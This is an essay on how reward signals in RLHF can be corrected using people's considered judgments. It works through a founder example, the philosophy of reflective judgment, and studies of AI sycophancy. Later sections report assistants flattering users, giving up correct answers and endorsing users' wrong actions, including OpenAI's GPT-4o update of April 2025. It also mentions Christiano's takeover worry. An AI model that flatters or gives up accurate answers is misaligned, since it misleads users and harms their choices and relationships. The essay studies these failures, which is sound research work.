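# Learning from what people prefer on reflection: using considered judgments to correct errors in AI reward signals

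## How models learn from ratings, and why later judgments matter

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train AI assistants on people's judgments of answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a language model's outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those judgments, and they then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Much of the human input consists of immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, which people give during an interaction or just after it. People sometimes change their minds about these ratings. A considered judgment is the one the same person reaches under better conditions, such as more time, more information or less pressure. Some researchers now try to measure how the two judgments differ and use the difference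 to correct the training.

Suppose a founder shows an assistant a business plan and gets two reviews. One praises the idea and suggests small changes. The other points out that the plan only works if customers pay twice what competitors charge. The founder prefers the flattering review at first, but prefers the frank one a week later, after rereading the plan. Ordinary RLHF uses only the first preference because it never receives the second.

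The second choice is not automatically more reliable. The founder may like the plan less after a bad night's sleep, or may be repeating something the assistant suggested in the meantime, and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a judgment considered. But if the later choice better reflects what the founder wanted from a review, the training signal is wrong, and collecting more ratings will not fix it.

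### From a comparison to a trained model

Early work on RLHF dealt with control problems, in which a program learns to move or steer something. OpenAI then applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported better summaries than those of models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a set of models that followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 and were also more truthful and less toxic. The case for training on ratings is therefore strong, and any criticism of ratings has to begin by acknowledging that they work.

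*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) treats InstructGPT's three steps as the canonical recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstration answers written by people. Next they collect raters' comparisons of the model's answers and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model gradually towards answers with higher scores. No person needs to look at the answers in that last step, because the reward model scores them in place of the raters. The language model is therefore also trained on any errors in how the reward model represents the raters' preferences.

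Developers collect comparisons because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In some interfaces, raters see two answers and choose the better one. Others offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the result to a win or loss before training. Many consumer products just put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer. A win in comparison data means only that an answer beat the alternative on the screen, so both reviews of the business plan could be poor and one of them would still win.

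The same book lists known biases in the data, including a preference for long answers and too much influence from an answer's opening words. It also lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since a rater with no stake in the plan is harder to flatter. In the example, the founder both writes the prompt and judges the replies.

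Practical pressures also favour quick ratings. A typical contract with a data supplier runs for about six weeks, with a delivery each week. Even a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Developers want comparisons between answers from the current version of their model, because data from other models trains it less well. The data therefore becomes less useful as the model changes. Giving every rater a week to reconsider would take up about a sixth of the contract.

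### What the formula assumes about the person

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B depends on the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 for a choice that the model put at 73% and 1.31 for one that it put at 27%, so training pushes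 the scores of winners up and the scores of losers down.

This formula is a rather crude description of people, and its users know it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and denies that it literally reduces human values to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its limitations: it doesn't allow ties, it combines every quality of an answer into one number, and it gives an answer the same score whatever the alternatives were. It also requires that someone who favours A over B and B over C tend to favour A over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences can be circular when different qualities dominate different comparisons. The founder might prefer a warm review to a blunt one for its tone, the blunt one to a long one for its brevity, and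 the long one to the warm one for its substance.

The assumption that matters most for the founder's change of mind is that the score r(A) does not change over time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this assumption to the method's origins in control engineering, where a reward is a stable function of what a system does. They point out that human preferences drift constantly. If developers pooled the founder's two choices, which favoured different reviews, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be zero, and the founder would appear indifferent despite having a preference on both days. In practice, developers have only today's choice, so the fitted scores favour the flattering review.

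The formula allows for only one sort of mistake, in which a person sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer by chance, more often when the scores are close. It has no term for conditions that push everyone the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Unlike a chance mistake, a preference for confident answers pushes the ratings in the same direction every time.

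### Why more data cures noise and not a lean

Suppose that 70% of people in the founder's position would prefer the frank review on reflection, and the other 30% would still prefer the flattering one. These figures are invented to show how differently two kinds of error affect them.

Random error comes first. People misread, lose patience or hit the wrong button, and 20% of all choices flip, whichever way they would have gone. Systematic error leans in one direction. Suppose instead that nobody misclicks, but 30% of those who would prefer the frank review on reflection choose the flattering one in the moment, because praise is pleasant and the flaw in the plan takes a while to sink in. For every 100 people:

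| Error in the immediate ratings | Of the 70 who prefer frankness on reflection | Of the 30 who prefer flattery on reflection | Total choosing the frank review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 choose frank | 0 choose frank | 70 |
| Random: 20% of all choices flip | 56 choose frank | 6 choose frank | 62 |
| Systematic: 30% of the first group slip | 49 choose frank | 0 choose frank | 49 |

The number of wrong labels is almost the same, 20 in the random case and 21 in the systematic one. The slips towards flattery all push in the same direction, so they don't cancel. Random flips partly do, which means they shrink the majority's lead but cannot reverse it unless half of all choices flip.

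In the formula, the frank review's true lead over the flattering one is 0.85 points. Random error reduces that lead to 0.49, which still favours the frank review. Systematic error changes it to -0.04, which slightly favours the flattering one.

With random error, the majority in a sample of 100 comparisons favours the frank review about 99% of the time. With systematic error, the majority favours it in about 42% of samples of 100, 26% of samples of 1,000, and 2% of samples of 10,000. When the error is systematic, more data therefore reduces the chance of getting the right answer by luck and leads to high statistical confidence in the wrong one.

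A bias in the ratings does not always reverse their order. In this example, the order reverses only if the slip rate exceeds two sevenths, or about 29%. Below that, the frank review still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin than it should. For many requests, such as converting a recipe to metric units, quick and considered ratings probably agree, which may be part of why RLHF works as well as it does.

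There is good experimental evidence that reward models can keep improving with more data even when many labels are randomly wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they knew the true score of every answer. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, built up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on them. The true quality of the answers selected by these smaller models rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that the selection could move far enough from the original model's usual behaviour. This growth is slow, but the trend held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. They suggest that extra samples average the noise out. Because the noise was centred on the true scores by design, the experiment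 doesn't show whether more data would also overcome errors that consistently favour certain answers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn distortions caused by a rater's state while rating. As a hypothetical example, if such a distortion moves the choice between two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, the gap between their fitted rewards grows from zero to 0.12 points, and the model may learn to reward whatever phrasing accompanied the shift. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistent answers about harm leaned towards the permissive side. Pooling more of these answers may not remove the effect.

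The last step of training amplifies small biases in people's choices. In the systematic case, 51% of people chose flattery, but a language model trained without restraint for the highest score will flatter nearly always. Developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point, which slows this shift but does not change its direction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the general point that this stage amplifies a reward model's errors. It also estimates the share of noise in several public datasets at 1.44% to 47.77%. I would not read much into the top figure as a rate of random flipping, because flips at that rate would remove about 95% of any majority's lead. More importantly, a noise rate does not measure the direction of errors, and the two rates in the table above hardly differ.

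Developers can't detect the lean from the totals of immediate ratings. If 49% of people choose the frank review, it could be that 70% prefer frankness on reflection and three in ten of them choose praise in the moment, or that 49% prefer frankness and nobody errs. Asking the same question twice exposes random error, since independent flips at a rate of 20% would make 32% of people contradict themselves. It is less likely to expose the lean, because a founder who enjoyed the praise the first time will probably enjoy it again ten minutes later. To tell the two populations apart, developers need paired judgments, in which the same person gives an immediate rating and a considered judgment of the same two reviews.

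### One person at two times, or two people

The 49% in the example reflects two kinds of disagreement. The 30 people who would prefer the flattering review even on reflection disagree with the other 70. They may knowingly want encouragement, and nothing in the example makes them mistaken. The 21 who slip make a choice they would disagree with on reflection.

Most of the literature on conflicting preferences deals with disagreement between people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many raters yields no neutral human preference, only a score that depends on who took part and how the developers combined their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that choices between two answers cannot reveal which types of rater a dataset contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

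These are serious problems, but solving them would not help the founder. If a developer built a separate reward model for every user, different people's tastes would no longer be pooled, but the founder's model would still learn from the founder's quick choices that the founder likes flattery. This case raises the question of which of one person's judgments should count, and when. Considered judgments are meant to answer that question, rather than whose preferences should count when people disagree.

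### Christiano's worry about what we can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, described the general problem in *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post. He wrote that machine learning will increase our ability to get what we can measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many approaches and keep those that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. The post contrasts other goals in the same way, such as reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. The founder's two reviews are another such pair, and it takes only seconds to learn whether the founder likes a review.

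Christiano feared that easily measured goals would prevail across society as optimisation grew stronger. In the comments on his post, he (paulfchristiano, 2019) imagined systems that train on videos of their predicted results, which people rate as acceptable or not. Such systems might well avoid killing anyone, but the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong.

The worry has since become more urgent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and the other speaker, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it rewards a high score rather than real help. Better ratings would address only part of the takeover risk. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, an interview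 from the same month, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Other sources of feedback

Human ratings are now one input among several. Developers also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI. They use models as judges more generally too, and Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest systems. When a program can check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or every sentence starts with the letter g, developers can reward success directly. Reinforcement learning overall now takes more computing power than the initial training on text, according to Lambert, and large runs use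 about a million practice environments.

All this may reduce the weight of any one person's thumbs-up, but it helps less in judging reviews of the business plan. No program can check whether such a review was good, and a model that acts as judge may have learned what a good review is partly from human ratings. The judge can follow written principles that favor frankness, but somebody still has to decide how much frankness this founder would have wanted, and the founder's quick choice is poor evidence of that.

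## What makes a judgment considered

To collect a considered judgment from the founder, a developer must first decide which conditions to improve. The founder could have more time, true information, a calmer mood or knowledge of what happened next. The developer could also require that the founder give the same answer when asked again, or that the answer fit the founder's other commitments. Often the founder would prefer the same review under all of these conditions, so the choice among them hardly matters. The invented cases below change one condition at a time for a founder who first preferred the flattering review.

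| Condition | What changes for the founder | Preferred review |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Rereads the plan over a week and notices the price problem | Frank |
| True information | Learns that competitors have just doubled their prices, so the frank review's objection no longer holds | Flattering |
| Calm | Gets over an argument with a business partner but rereads nothing | Flattering, as before |
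| Known consequences | Drops the plan because of the frank review, then watches a rival get rich with the same idea | Flattering |
| Stability | Answers on four different days and switches each time | Neither |
| Consistency | Remembers demanding blunt criticism from every colleague | Frank |

Each of these conditions can mislead on its own. Given a week, the founder may notice a flaw in the plan, but may also grow more attached to it. The rival may have been lucky, in which case the frank review was good advice that turned out badly. A founder can also hold the same mistaken view all year.

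An experiment can't settle which condition should count, because it would need a measure of success, which is itself in dispute. Philosophers have worked on the problem for decades, mostly with ethics in mind, and they favour different rows of the table.

### Rawls and undistorted judgments

The term "considered judgment" owes much to the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. He planned to pick out the judgments most likely to be correct and then look for principles that would yield the same verdicts.

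Rawls required judges to have ordinary intelligence, knowledge of the facts, an open mind, some awareness of their own biases, and the ability to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then set seven conditions for the judgment itself. The judge must not suffer for the verdict, and must not gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests. The judge must look carefully into the facts and hear all sides, and must feel sure of the answer. Competent judges must give the same answer in similar cases at other times. Finally, the judge must not reach the answer by consciously applying an ethical principle.

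The last condition excludes some judgments that many people would call considered precisely because a principle supports them. Rawls excluded them because he wanted to test principles against judgments, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot test that principle. For the same reason, he defined competent judges without reference to their verdicts. Developers need the same precaution, because if they count a judgment as considered only when it favours the frank review, they learn nothing from finding that considered judgments favour frankness.

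Not everything on Rawls's list applies to the founder. The founder stands to gain from the choice, which would disqualify a judge, but a rating of personal advice is supposed to reflect the person's own interests. Agreement among judges is also hard to require here. When the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism, O'Neil replied in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls relies only on judgments that competent judges share. This reply works better for justice than for encouragement, because there is no reason to expect competent judges to agree on how much encouragement one founder should want. At most, the founder's judgment can agree with the one they made last week.

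Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, gave a looser description of considered judgments. People can set aside the judgments they make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He thought the remaining judgments might still be distorted, so he added a step in which people compare their judgments about cases with principles that might explain them, and revise one or the other until they fit. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

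Suppose the founder prefers a frank review of the business plan but a warm one of a speech due in an hour. "Point out flaws while I can still fix them" explains both preferences. Then the founder remembers resenting a friend who criticised the half-written first chapter of the founder's novel, even though there was plenty of time to fix it. The founder can attribute the resentment to vanity and keep the principle, or revise the principle to allow for early drafts. Once nothing more needs changing, the founder has reached an equilibrium, at least for these three cases.

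Rawls distinguished a modest version of this process, in which a person makes the views they already have more consistent, from an ambitious one, in which they weigh every possible view and every relevant argument. Moral philosophy is concerned with the second, but he doubted that anyone could complete it. He also left open whether such an equilibrium exists or is unique, since the starting judgments or the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up. The founder might settle on a different principle if the novel came to mind before the speech. A developer who asks people to reflect on several cases should therefore record the order in which they consider them.

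### Desires about desires

A person's commitments include desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt (1971) called second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He described a drug addict who hates the addiction and struggles against it in vain. This addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt contrasted this addict with one who never asks which desire should win, and with another who is delighted to be addicted and would restore the craving if it faded.

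Some founders enjoy praise and choose it but wish they didn't, while others see nothing wrong with enjoying it. Both groups give the same thumbs-up, but only the first would want a developer to correct for it.

When asking a founder about second-order desires, it is better to ask which preference they want the assistant to act on, because a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand patients, but does not want to take it. A founder may likewise wish to be someone who enjoys criticism without wanting any today.

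Frankfurt admitted that people can form these higher desires without serious thought. One can also ask whether the founder wants to want frankness, then whether the founder wants that, and so on without end. He answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves nothing further to ask. That stops the regress, but people can also commit wholeheartedly to bad ideas.

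### What a fully informed person would advise

Other philosophers used information as the test. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. If the founder stopped liking the flattering review after studying the competitors' price lists enough times, that liking would not count as rational.

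A 1986 essay by Railton, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), introduced an important variation. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad, craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton imagined Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information and flawless practical reasoning, and asked what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want in Lonnie's situation. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids.

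The business plan example shows why it matters to ask what a fully informed founder would advise, rather than what they would want for themselves. This founder would already know what was wrong with the plan, so they would have no use for either review. But they would probably recommend the frank review to the actual founder.

Railton thought that facts about Lonnie's body make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts explain the advice. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post about Railton's view, raised the question of whether something is good for me because my ideal self would choose it, or whether my ideal self would choose it because it is good for me. Railton's view implies the second. If he was right, a considered judgment is evidence of what serves the founder, but it can be misleading.

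Real people get some of this information through trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy a 7-Up and feels better. After a few more trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels unwell, perhaps without knowing why. Railton warned that such learning becomes less reliable as the link between a choice and its results becomes less direct. The founder enjoys the praise at once, but the unsold stock piles up a year later and could have many other causes.

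Information can also create new wants. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Dave, a lonely man who would love a cat but has never thought of getting one. Similarly, the founder might do best with a third review that suggests trying the price on ten customers, but reflecting on the two existing reviews would not add that review to the data.

### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

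Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that people can fully understand some ways of living only by living them, and living one way can spoil their appreciation of another. Someone who has run a large company can't know how it feels to run a corner shop and never have wanted more. If the ideal adviser lives each life in turn, the earlier lives affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives avoids that problem but makes the lives hard to compare. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's characters shape how they take in information, and that the information may change their characters, so there is no neutral viewpoint from which to judge every life. More recently, Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*,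 argues that the approach can hardly achieve all its goals.

Defenders can reply that a judgment needs only the information relevant to the decision. The founder can choose between two reviews without comparing whole lives, and an accurate price list is enough to correct a mistake about prices. This reply is weaker for bigger decisions. If the founder is really deciding whether to leave a secure job, developers shouldn't call the resulting judgment fully informed, because no list of facts can make it so.

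In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different objection, against behavioural economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. They argued that these economists treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no psychological reason to believe such an agent exists. Someone who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake one day and fruit the next, may have made no mistake in reasoning, and being more intelligent wouldn't help them discover which dessert they truly prefer. Similarly, a founder who likes whichever review comes first may have no hidden ranking to recover. Developers can look for such cases by asking again with the options in a different order.

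A considered judgment doesn't have to uncover anything, though. The founder can make up their mind on the spot and reasonably ask the assistant to respect the result. But then a developer can't call the earlier choice an error merely because it differs from the later one. The developer has to identify a fault, such as a false belief about prices.

### Extrapolating a person's wishes

The AI version of the ideal adviser dates from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, asked what goal people should give an AI far more capable than themselves. He proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more, could think more quickly, were closer to the people they would like to be and had matured further together, to the extent that their wishes agree. The proposal combines better information with second-order desires. In *What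 I Think, If Not Why*, he described the task in Rawls's terms, as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In an ordinary sense Fred wants box B, and he would say so if he looked inside. Yudkowsky called this a short-distance extrapolation, because Fred would readily agree with it once someone explained. At medium distance, Fred would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. An extrapolation can also fail to give a clear answer, either because nobody can predict what the person would come to want, which Yudkowsky called "spread", or because the person's wishes contradict each other, which he called "muddle".

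For the founder, reading the price list is a small step in learning, and a business degree is a larger one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. Such contrasts suggest that learning may replace a person's goals rather than refine them. After ten years of studying philosophy, the founder might consider the whole business trivial, and that judgment would be little help in choosing a review today.

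Yudkowsky tried to limit the danger of extrapolating people's wishes too far. In his proposal, the AI gives less weight to an extrapolated wish the more distant or unpredictable it is, and a wish for the AI to do something loses weight much faster than a warning against doing it. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI might protect existing cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess. Developers can apply the same caution to training data without a superintelligence. They can use a judgment as a label if it takes little extrapolation, treat it as a reason to check further if it takes a lot, and leave muddled cases unlabelled.

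### When the first reaction is better

Reflection doesn't always improve on a first reaction. Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses a case in which it doesn't. Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, is helping Jim escape from slavery. He has grown up among slaveholders and believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, so he resolves to turn Jim in. When the moment comes, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for being weak.

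Huck's sympathy was right and his principle was wrong. More time might not have helped him, since he had held the principle for years. Stability, consistency and the agreement of every respectable person he knew also favoured the principle.

Rawls's defenders can answer that Huck's principle was never a considered judgment. A competent judge must imagine what slavery means to Jim, and in reflective equilibrium a strong reaction to a case can overturn a principle. That seems correct, but it means that a developer can't get a considered judgment just by giving people time and then asking for their principles. Bennett himself wanted people to check their principles against their sympathies, though not always to follow their sympathies. For example, if the founder winces at a review that is contemptuous as well as frank, that reaction is useful information, even if the founder believes that professionals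 shouldn't wince.

Asking for reasons can also make people's judgments worse. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, probably because they gave too much weight to qualities they could easily put into words.

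Students may be entitled to disagree with experts about jam, but a 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues measured students' satisfaction with their own choices. Those who had to give reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Both experiments tested the effect of having to give reasons, not of extra time or a second taste, so they leave open whether other kinds of reflection help. The price problem is easy to put into words, so writing down reasons may help the founder notice it. Tone is harder to describe, so it may be better to let the founder reread both reviews on another day and choose without giving reasons.

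### Correcting means and correcting ends

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and any developer who replaces a person's rating with a supposedly better one risks it. The risk is smaller when the correction concerns the means to a person's goal, not the goal itself. Fred wants the diamond, and choosing box B gets it for him. If the founder wants a profitable business and mistakenly believes that the flattering review describes one, the frank review serves the founder's goal. But if the founder knows the plan is weak and wants encouragement after a miserable month, a developer who substitutes the frank review replaces the founder's goal with another.

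People don't always know which of these cases they are in, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred's supposed reason for wanting to kill Steve is that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Without the hatred, the idea would horrify him. A milder version of this test would work on the founder, who might claim to like the flattering review because it is better organised. The developer can reorganise the frank review in the same way and ask again. If the founder still prefers the flattering one, organisation was probably not the main reason.

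For dealings between people, Yudkowsky suggested stopping at the point where a friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky made an exception for extreme danger, because he didn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it anyway. Rating a business plan is far less dangerous, so if a founder has seen the price list and still wants the flattering review, that preference should stay in the data.

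### Why the developer wants the judgment

The right conditions also depend on what the judgment is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate AI outputs. In the extension role, they try to answer as the developers would. In the evidence role, they provide independent information about a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have standing to decide because of who they are, usually a representative sample of the public.

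OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences, and they chose raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. Raters in this role need clear instructions and worked examples. A week of private reflection might make them worse at the job, because they could come to disagree with the developers.

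Judgments used as evidence about facts require expertise and time to check, but those used as evidence about a community's reactions may require neither. If a developer wants to know whether most readers would find a joke offensive, their quick reactions may be more informative than their opinions after a seminar on humour. Where reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, it may be right to treat a group's judgment as authoritative. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The group needs a fair hearing of the arguments, and the developers can't discard members for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

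Coyne argues that developers can't treat raters as both an authority and an extension of themselves, because choosing raters who agree with them removes the independence on which the raters' authority depends. Developers who present raters as an authority but use them as an extension also appear to hand over responsibility for the model's behaviour when they have kept most of it. The same could happen with considered judgments. A developer might keep adjusting the conditions for reflection until founders chose the frank review, then claim that the assistant served the founders' own deeper preferences.

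Coyne writes about people hired to rate outputs, but the roles also help divide up the founder's choice. A market analyst may know better than the founder whether competitors really charge half as much, since that is a matter of evidence, but it is up to the founder how much encouragement they want. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities for this kind of reason. A single thumbs-up combines the two questions, so nobody can tell afterwards which one the founder was answering.

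### Choosing the conditions and recording the choice

A developer can apply these ideas by identifying the suspected error in the immediate rating, then changing the condition that would correct it and as little else as possible. This takes five steps.

1. Write down what the judgment is for: copying the developers' standards, learning a fact or a common opinion, or letting the person decide.
2. Name the suspected error, and check that correcting it would serve an end the person already has.
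3. Choose the condition that addresses that error. A false belief calls for information, anger for a calmer moment, and an overlooked detail for a second reading. Ask for written reasons only if people can easily put the important considerations into words.
4. Before collecting any answers, decide how to treat people who don't change their minds and people who keep changing them. The first group's original ratings should stand, and the second group's cases should count as unsettled.
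5. Keep both judgments, along with the time between them, everything the person saw in the meantime and who supplied it. If the assistant supplied it, the assistant may have shaped the answer.

In the founder's case, the developer might write that they wanted to learn which review better served the founder's goal of making a profit, and that they suspected the founder had overlooked the price assumption. Two days after the first choice, the founder saw a current price list from a trade association and reread both reviews. The founder switched to the frank review, without having to give reasons, and chose it again a week later. When asked which choice the assistant should follow in future, the founder picked the later one for business plans and the earlier one for speeches due in an hour.

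## Evidence that approval and later endorsement come apart

Developers of ordinary assistants collect users' immediate ratings but not their considered judgments of the same answers, so most evidence of a gap between the two is indirect. Some studies show that people rate agreeable answers highly whether or not the answers are good. Others show that people approve of advice that outsiders think is bad for the person receiving it. A few find that users regret what they did with an answer, and this regret is the closest of the three to a considered judgment.

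### Ratings that reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. For example, the assistants praised an argument more warmly when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure. The researchers looked for a cause in the comparisons that developers use for training, and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

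Nobody later asked these raters whether they had changed their minds. Some of them probably didn't know the correct answer and would have chosen it after looking it up. Others may just have liked being agreed with.

In April 2025 OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On Friday 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

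The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had reason to think would help because a thumbs-down usually means an answer went wrong. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked good when tested alone, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

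Immediate approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Ratings and usage from a small group of users who tried the new version suggested that they liked it. The company's standard tests looked good too, though none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision. Checking a model with the same kind of thumbs-up ratings it was trained on will miss any error that both sets of ratings share.

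In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It didn't report whether the users who had liked the update later thought worse of it.

### Advice that outsiders think is bad

Outsiders can offer a second opinion on how someone treated another person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong. Eleven AI models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

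The research, first released in October 2025 and later published in *Science*, also included three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the Reddit posters and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants who received endorsement rated themselves as more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones.

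Participants also rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In one experiment, they trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Flattery may therefore still work on users who are sceptical of AI.

Participants gave all these answers straight after the exchange, so the experiments don't measure what they thought later. Someone who decided not to apologise might come to regret it or remain glad of it. In the real conflicts, the researchers also heard only one side, so some participants may have been right that they owed nobody an apology.

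Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave people more time to notice a problem. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

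Here the participants themselves reported the harm, though the satisfaction measure was exploratory and the difference was small. They may never have connected the harm with the AI. A user who doesn't connect a harm with the assistant has no reason to lower its rating, however long the developer waits before asking.

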